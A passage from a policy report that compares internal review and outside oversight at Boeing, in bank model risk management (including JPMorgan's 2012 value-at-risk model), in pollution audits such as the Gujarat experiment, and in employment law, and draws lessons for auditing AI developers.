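In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, during certification, 39% of the unit members who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure changed any particular finding about MCAS. Also, staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report. But a separate review by American and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review of 2019, also found signs of undue pressure on unit members working on the MAX's certification.

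Other people involved never had complete information about MCAS. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but did not fully update the certification documents. The joint review found that the documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA did not know enough about it to judge whether the work was safe to delegate. A conscientious engineer could therefore have correctly approved one part of the system and still missed the danger.

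### Reform and the expert panel

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each new unit member and assign its own advisers to the unit. Supervisors at an aircraft manufacturer who interfere with unit members face civil penalties. The FAA must also review the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings on critical design features.

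Boeing made its own changes, separating the unit's management from the design engineers and business units in 2021 and giving unit members an ombudsperson in 2022 to advise them on problems at work.

The act also ordered the expert panel's review, which began in March 2023. Panel members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. They concluded that the 2021 restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings. Some employees who check Boeing's planes doubted they could raise concerns safely (Koenig, 2024).

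The panel found no objective evidence of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's own descriptions. However, the panel's access was limited. All requests went through two Boeing contacts, and confidentiality agreements kept proprietary information out of the report. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

In September 2024, the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, so it is still in effect in 2026. The agency had earlier taken back one delegated task, issuing the final safety certificate for each new plane, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It began to return this task in September 2025 by letting Boeing issue certificates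 for some of these planes in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore withdraw a single task and restore it gradually without ending all delegation.

### How banks check their models

Banks use models to turn data into estimates, such as how many borrowers will stop paying or how much a set of trades could lose. An error in a model can go unnoticed for months while the bank relies on it to lend or trade. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks how to guard against such errors. The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance.

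Suppose a bank builds a model to predict defaults on home loans. It first enters the model in a firm-wide inventory, which covers models in use, under development and recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, its inputs, any limits on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned reviews. Without this inventory, a reviewer might never learn about models the lending department hadn't submitted.

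The bank then has the model validated by people who did not build it, will not use it and have no stake in whether it passes. They question its assumptions and change the inputs slightly to see whether the results change sharply. They might find, for example, that the developers used only data from years when house prices were rising. If the problems are significant, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until they are fixed. If the problems are too severe to fix, the bank should reject the model.

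The reviewers keep checking the model after the bank starts using it. They compare its predictions with what borrowers do, a check called back-testing. They also look at how often loan officers override the model, because frequent overrides can mean it needs revision. The bank reviews each model at least once a year, and its internal auditors check that the inventory is complete and that the reviewers are doing their job.

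The regulators wanted "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has poor incentives if their bonus depends on the trading desk, and lacks competence if they cannot follow the mathematics. Influence is harder to judge from an organisation chart. The regulators suggested looking for cases in which the bank had changed a model or restricted its use because of a review.

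### JPMorgan's new risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the losses in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The office measured its risk partly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much it could lose in a day. JPMorgan calculated VaR at the 95% level, so at the office's limit of $95 million, it would expect to lose more than that on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit for several days, and senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase in the bank's overall limit.

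The office already had a new model in preparation. When it took effect at the end of January, the office's reported VaR fell by half:

| | Office's VaR | Compared with the $95 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, late January 2012 | $132 million | $37 million over |
| New model, days later | $66 million | $29 million under |

The office was now well within its limit without having sold its risky positions, and its traders kept adding to them. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

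JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the investment office, had approved the new model. The reviewers knew that staff copied data by hand into the model's spreadsheets and that this could cause errors. They approved it on the understanding that the office would automate the process, but the office never did. According to the bank's own inquiry, the reviewers may have hurried and overlooked such flaws because the office was pressing for approval.

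One of the spreadsheets also had a formula that mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, dividing the 2-point change by the average, 5%, gives the correct result of 40%, while dividing it by the sum, 10%, gives only 20%. The mistake made markets look about half as volatile as they were, although other differences between the new and old models may explain part of the fall.

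In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and corrected its Chief Investment Office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The regulators had issued their guidance almost ten months before the model took effect, and JPMorgan already had the separate reviewers it called for. Those reviewers found a weakness in the model but let the bank use it before the weakness was fixed. The guidance also recommended testing both an adjusted model and the original against actual results. A longer comparison could have shown whether the lower figure was right before the office relied on it to make more trades.

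### The 2026 guidance

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017, with a shorter and looser text. Banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
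|---|---|---|
| Main banks concerned | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mostly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Inventory | Banks "should maintain" one | "Common industry practice" |
| Independence of reviewers | Generally no role in building or using the model | "Sufficient independence" to stay objective |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
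| Internal audit | Should assess the whole system | Described for banks where audit is part of it |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, but ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how a bank organises its risk staff. Under the 2011 version, regulators were also supposed to judge independence by results. JPMorgan's experience supports this approach, since its separate review group did not stop the model. Still, a reviewer in a separate group can more easily refuse a colleague, and an examiner can check reporting lines more easily than rigour.

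The regulators also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. A bank's reviewers can no longer warn executives that ignoring the guidance will by itself draw criticism from examiners, but banks can spend less time documenting models that hardly matter. The change is also evidence that requirements for internal review can loosen, as some rules for university review boards did after 2017.

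### Examiners inside the bank

The largest American banks also have resident examiners, government employees who supervise them full time, often in the bank's own offices. They can demand records, question staff and follow a problem from month to month. The outside evaluators now starting to work inside AI developers have a similar view of the company, but the developers invite them, whereas a bank cannot refuse its examiners, choose them or set their pay.

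The OCC had about 65 examiners assigned to JPMorgan, but despite their access they did not act in time. In 2010 they told the bank's investment office to document its investment decisions better, but they did not make sure that it did. In January 2012 the OCC received emails disclosing that the office had exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and that a new model would sharply reduce its VaR. The Senate subcommittee found that the OCC did not question this at the time. It also found that the bank's regular reports had omitted information that would have drawn attention to the losses.

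Examiners can at least correct a mistake like this later, with penalties if necessary. In 2013 JPMorgan paid about $920 million to American and British regulators over the affair.

### Which reviewers are stronger

| | Boeing's unit members | Bank model reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Make official findings for the FAA, which must certify a design before airlines can use it | Can restrict or reject a model if the bank gives them that power; most models need no government approval |
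| Independence | Boeing selects and pays them; the FAA approves new members | The bank selects and pays them |
| Regulator's view inside | An FAA team oversees the unit, but relies heavily on Boeing's account of its designs | Examiners can inspect the models, the reviews and the trades |

Boeing's unit members have more formal authority than bank reviewers, because Boeing needs their findings, or the FAA's, to get an aircraft certified. But this also gives managers a stronger reason to press them for approval. At the largest banks, an examiner can look at the same model as the bank's reviewers without waiting for them to report a problem. At both Boeing and JPMorgan, the regulator received too little information about the danger or did too little with what it had.

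### The limits of the comparison with AI

Aviation and banking have agreed ways to recognise failure. Aircraft designers must show that any fault that would cause a crash is extremely improbable, which the FAA usually takes to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Decades of accident records help designers estimate how often parts break. A bank learns every trading day whether its losses exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. With a 95% model, that should happen on about 12 days in a year of 250 trading days, so 40 such days would be strong evidence that the model is faulty.

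AI developers have no comparable record for the severe harms in their safety frameworks. If a company estimates that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, a year without an attack does little to confirm the estimate, because such attacks are rare anyway. An independent reviewer with full access would have the same problem. AI developers can copy the separation of reviewers from builders, the inventory and the power to hold a model back, but they can't back-test their estimates against real disasters.

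The measurements used in aviation and banking helped less with the problems that started the two failures. Boeing misjudged how quickly startled pilots would react to a fault, and JPMorgan relied on a new model that had little track record. AI reviewers often face both difficulties because they have to predict how people will use each new system and how the system will behave.

The bank regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their 2026 guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving". They said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) that they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI. In the meantime, banks must work out their own controls for these systems.

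## What studies of other regulated firms show about required self-checking

The failures at Boeing and JPMorgan show how internal review can go wrong, but not whether firms required to check themselves behave better, on average, than firms that aren't. Studies comparing large numbers of firms, mostly in pollution control, have found that required self-checking can change what firms do, and that auditors report more honestly when the firm they audit does not choose or pay them.

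### When required planning suits a problem

Coglianese and Lazer worked out when a regulator should use management-based regulation, which makes firms plan their own controls. A limit on the harm works if the regulator can measure the harm cheaply, and prescribed equipment works if firms are much alike and their technology changes slowly. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither approach would work, because the firms then know far more about their own risks than the regulator does.

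Under rules from 1996, each US meat or poultry plant has to find the points in its own process where it can stop contamination. It sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks that it meets the limit, and corrects the process when it does not. Plants have to do this themselves because they differ too much for one set of equipment rules, and because inspectors cannot detect bacteria by looking at and smelling carcasses. Laboratory tests are not enough either, since a plant may have to ship fresh meat before its results come back.

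Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this reasoning to AI, which has many uses, changes quickly and can do harm in ways no regulator could list in advance. They would require firms to document what a system is for, look for ways it could fail, and open their records to regulators or outside auditors. They accept fixed rules for a few well-understood dangers. For example, a regulator might require a chatbot to give crisis line details to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

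Even where planning suits the problem, firms may do it badly. Coglianese and Lazer expect some to spend as little as they can on planning and to write plans that are cheap to carry out. Regulators can respond with more specific requirements. Massachusetts requires plants that use toxic chemicals to evaluate "appropriate" ways of using less, a requirement that an inspector will struggle to enforce. The federal rules on chemical accidents list eight subjects that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. An inspector can check those easily, but a longer list leaves the firm less room to adapt. California's SB 53 falls between the two, listing ten topics and letting the developer decide what to say about each.

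How often inspectors need to visit depends on what they are looking for. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, government inspectors were in meat plants continuously but visited fish processors only about once a year. A yearly visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but not that staff clean the work surfaces every day, because they may clean only when the inspector is there. Monitoring AI agents is more like the cleaning, since a company can have a good monitoring program and fail to switch it on, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

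### Toxic releases in fourteen states

In the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those that had to plan with changes at those that did not.

Comparing changes matters because pollution might have been falling everywhere. Suppose, using invented numbers, that releases fell by 30% in states with planning laws and by 20% elsewhere. Only the extra 10 points could be due to the laws. Bennear found that the total weight of toxic chemicals released did fall more at plants with a planning duty. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at the source, which a plant might do by replacing a toxic solvent with a safer one.

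Laws of this kind could be quite weak. Massachusetts required each plant to have a plan certified by a state-authorised planner, but the plant did not have to carry it out, and the public could not see it. Coglianese and Lazer suggest one reason planning might work anyway. A plant that wastes chemicals also wastes money, and a compulsory review may turn up savings that nobody had thought worth looking for. By contrast, an AI developer that finds a dangerous ability in a model usually has to spend money or delay a launch, so it has less reason to act on its own review.

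The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, states chose whether to pass these laws, and the ones that did may have differed in other ways that reduced pollution. Second, the data came from the plants' own reports to a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution planning, points out that closer monitoring could make reported releases go up or down, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. For example, a plant that starts measuring properly may report higher releases even if its actual releases stay the same.

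Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after food safety planning rules took effect, though they add that good results are never guaranteed. Coglianese and Nash doubted that such strategies would work well or reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

In a 2010 study of American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when firms that promise to police themselves follow through. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it. Regulators do not choose whom to inspect at random, so inspection may not explain the whole difference. But the result is a bad sign for the White House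 accord, which puts no agency in charge of checking whether companies comply.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves. The auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution.

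An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but these existing safeguards did not work. A plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They took all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit and randomly put half under new rules for two years.

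| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat fee that covers the work |
| Who checks the auditor | Hardly anyone | A technical agency, which repeats a random sample of the measurements without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate reports, from the second year |

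Duflo and colleagues also repeated measurements at some plants under the usual system and found that auditors there were hiding violations. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true one was above it. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were.

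False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

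More honest audits hardly raised the share of readings within the legal limit. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, probably because an accurate report was likely to bring them a serious penalty. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

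Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that pay mattered, since auditors' reported readings jumped at the start of the second year, when the reward for accuracy began. The study lasted only two years, and in a longer one the people repeating the measurements might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers put the gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

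The regulator kept the reform. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the research, officials approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012, and the new system began in January 2015.

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did, while California's experts have suggested that the state might assign auditors. The evidence from Gujarat supports assignment, but rechecks worked there because a second team could measure the same chimney or drain a couple of weeks later. A second AI auditor can similarly check whether a monitoring program was running or a required test took place, but a judgement that a model is unlikely to help a terrorist can't be rechecked in this way. Keeping auditors independent would also be harder in AI, because there are only a handful of large developers and the same few people would keep meeting.

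### How firms can shape the law they must obey

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist who studied employment law, gave a reason to doubt that required reviews will stay meaningful, even if every firm has one. She argued that when a law is vague, firms design their own structures for complying with it, and courts gradually accept those structures as compliance. She called this "legal endogeneity", meaning that the law partly comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

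Her main example was discrimination at work:

1. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, equal opportunity offices and internal complaint procedures. They told employers that these would help protect them from lawsuits, well before the courts had settled the matter.
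3. Other employers copied them, until having a complaint procedure became a sign of a responsible company.
4. Judges began to treat the procedures as evidence that an employer was acting fairly. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can often defend itself against a claim of harassment by a supervisor. It must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help it offered.

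Suppose a supervisor harasses an employee, and she doesn't report it because the manager who handles complaints is the supervisor's friend. A careful judge would ask whether the complaint procedure was any use to her, but Edelman feared that many judges would consider only that the company had one and she hadn't used it.

In 2011 she and her colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to defer to employers' internal structures without examining whether those structures worked. The study covers only the minority of disputes that reached a written opinion. Deferring to a procedure is reasonable when the procedure is good, so the trend is worrying only to the extent that judges did not check whether it was.

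AI law has gone through some of the same steps, since developers designed safety frameworks before legislators made them compulsory. If the next step follows, a court might accept a company's safety committee as proof of reasonable care without asking whether the committee could have stopped anything.

### Why reviews might keep growing

Jason Crawford (2023) worries that requirements will keep growing, as some critics think they have at university review boards. He attributes this to reviewers being blamed for harm they approved but hardly ever for delay. Removing a rule also looks like not caring about safety, so it rarely happens.

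He takes much of his evidence from the history of the Food and Drug Administration. At first, the agency could act only against medicines already on sale. In 1937 a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. A law the next year required firms to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, but a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not reply within 60 days. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked, extended the deadline to 180 days and ended automatic approval. The rules became stricter even though the existing review had kept thalidomide off the American market.

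Crawford also quotes a former official whose team was ready to recommend a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The official's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, saying, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

Companies can develop the same habit without a regulator. Crawford cites a former Google employee who wrote that a minor change to a minor product needed more than 15 approvals. He thinks a company that works this way eventually loses ground to competitors, which a government agency doesn't have. He would sometimes replace advance review with liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. He credits a change in liability law with leading factories to invest in safety, which he says eventually cut injury rates by about 90%. Liability would work less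 well for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

Crawford picked these cases to illustrate his argument, so they cannot show how common the ratchet is. He acknowledges that building codes and restaurant inspections seem to have improved safety without crippling their industries, and he asks what made them different. Some of the rules for university research and bank models have also loosened.

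### Telling the two apart

Edelman and Crawford would both expect a company under outside requirements to produce more policies, committees and records. Counting pages therefore cannot settle which of them is right about a particular system. Other evidence could:

| Evidence | If Edelman is right | If Crawford is right |
|---|---|---|
| What reviews do to projects | Dangerous ones go ahead much as before | Harmless ones face growing delays and refusals |
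| What changes after an accident | The company adds procedures, but reviewers gain little power | Reviewers become stricter, including with low-risk work |
| How courts and regulators treat a firm that had the right procedures but still caused harm | Leniently | Harshly, so reviewers learn to refuse |

The most direct way to test Edelman's view against Crawford's would be to give reviewers at several companies the same mix of dangerous and harmless proposals. Approval of the dangerous ones would support Edelman and rejection of the harmless ones would support Crawford, though a poor system could do both. The veterans' hospitals study was an accidental version of this test, with a single low-risk proposal that went to 43 review boards. The boards scrutinized it heavily, which fits Crawford better.

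Researchers studying AI developers would need to know how dangerous the models that reviewers held back turned out to be, and how long reviewers delayed harmless updates. A single case, such as OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, cannot show how a company's reviewers usually behave.

### Review boards for algorithms

Some organisations that use AI have set up internal boards to review it without being legally required to. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports on interviews, held between July and September 2023, with 17 people who worked with AI or data science at companies, universities, government bodies and non-profits. Eight worked at organisations with a review board, and six of those eight were in health care or finance, which already had a strong culture of regulation.

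Five of the eight boards could decide whether a system went ahead. The other three, including the only one at a technology company, could not. Review times also varied. At one financial firm, low-risk systems got approval almost instantly and complex ones took two to four weeks. At one health organisation, the full process could take more than a year.

Hardly anyone could say whether their board worked. Some counted reviews, approvals or overdue problems, but nobody had a clear standard for success. One person judged their board by the absence of public failures, but an ineffective board could also avoid those by luck. Hadley and colleagues heard that companies often fire responsible-AI teams first when those teams cannot show what they have prevented.

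The interviews give both Edelman and Crawford some support. Four people worried that governance could be a marketing exercise, and seven mentioned the burden of extra bureaucracy. The most common complaint, from 13 of the 17, was tension between responsible AI and profit. They said that fitting the review into the organisation's existing checks helped most, followed by support from its leaders.

The study is small and relies on interviewees' accounts of their own employers. The researchers recruited some of them at a conference on fairness and accountability, so the group was probably more interested in the subject than most. Few of these employers were doing anything like training a frontier model. The interviews are better evidence of how such boards operate than of how common they are.

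### Whether AI companies keep their promises

The closest thing to a measurement for large AI developers is a 2025 study of the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

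Wang and colleagues could score only public information, and companies have the best reasons for secrecy about security, so a low security score may not mean weak security. High scores can mislead too. Gujarat's auditors would have scored very well on this kind of test, because they filed their reports and the contents looked satisfactory.

The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because a company may have tested its models before 2023 and promised only to continue. Researchers would need to compare the same companies before and after they signed, or compare them with similar developers that never signed. The second comparison is difficult because nearly all the leading American developers signed. The state laws may offer a better opportunity, since most of their duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold. Researchers could compare companies just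 above the threshold with companies just below it, if enough developers are near it and both groups let someone check their practices.
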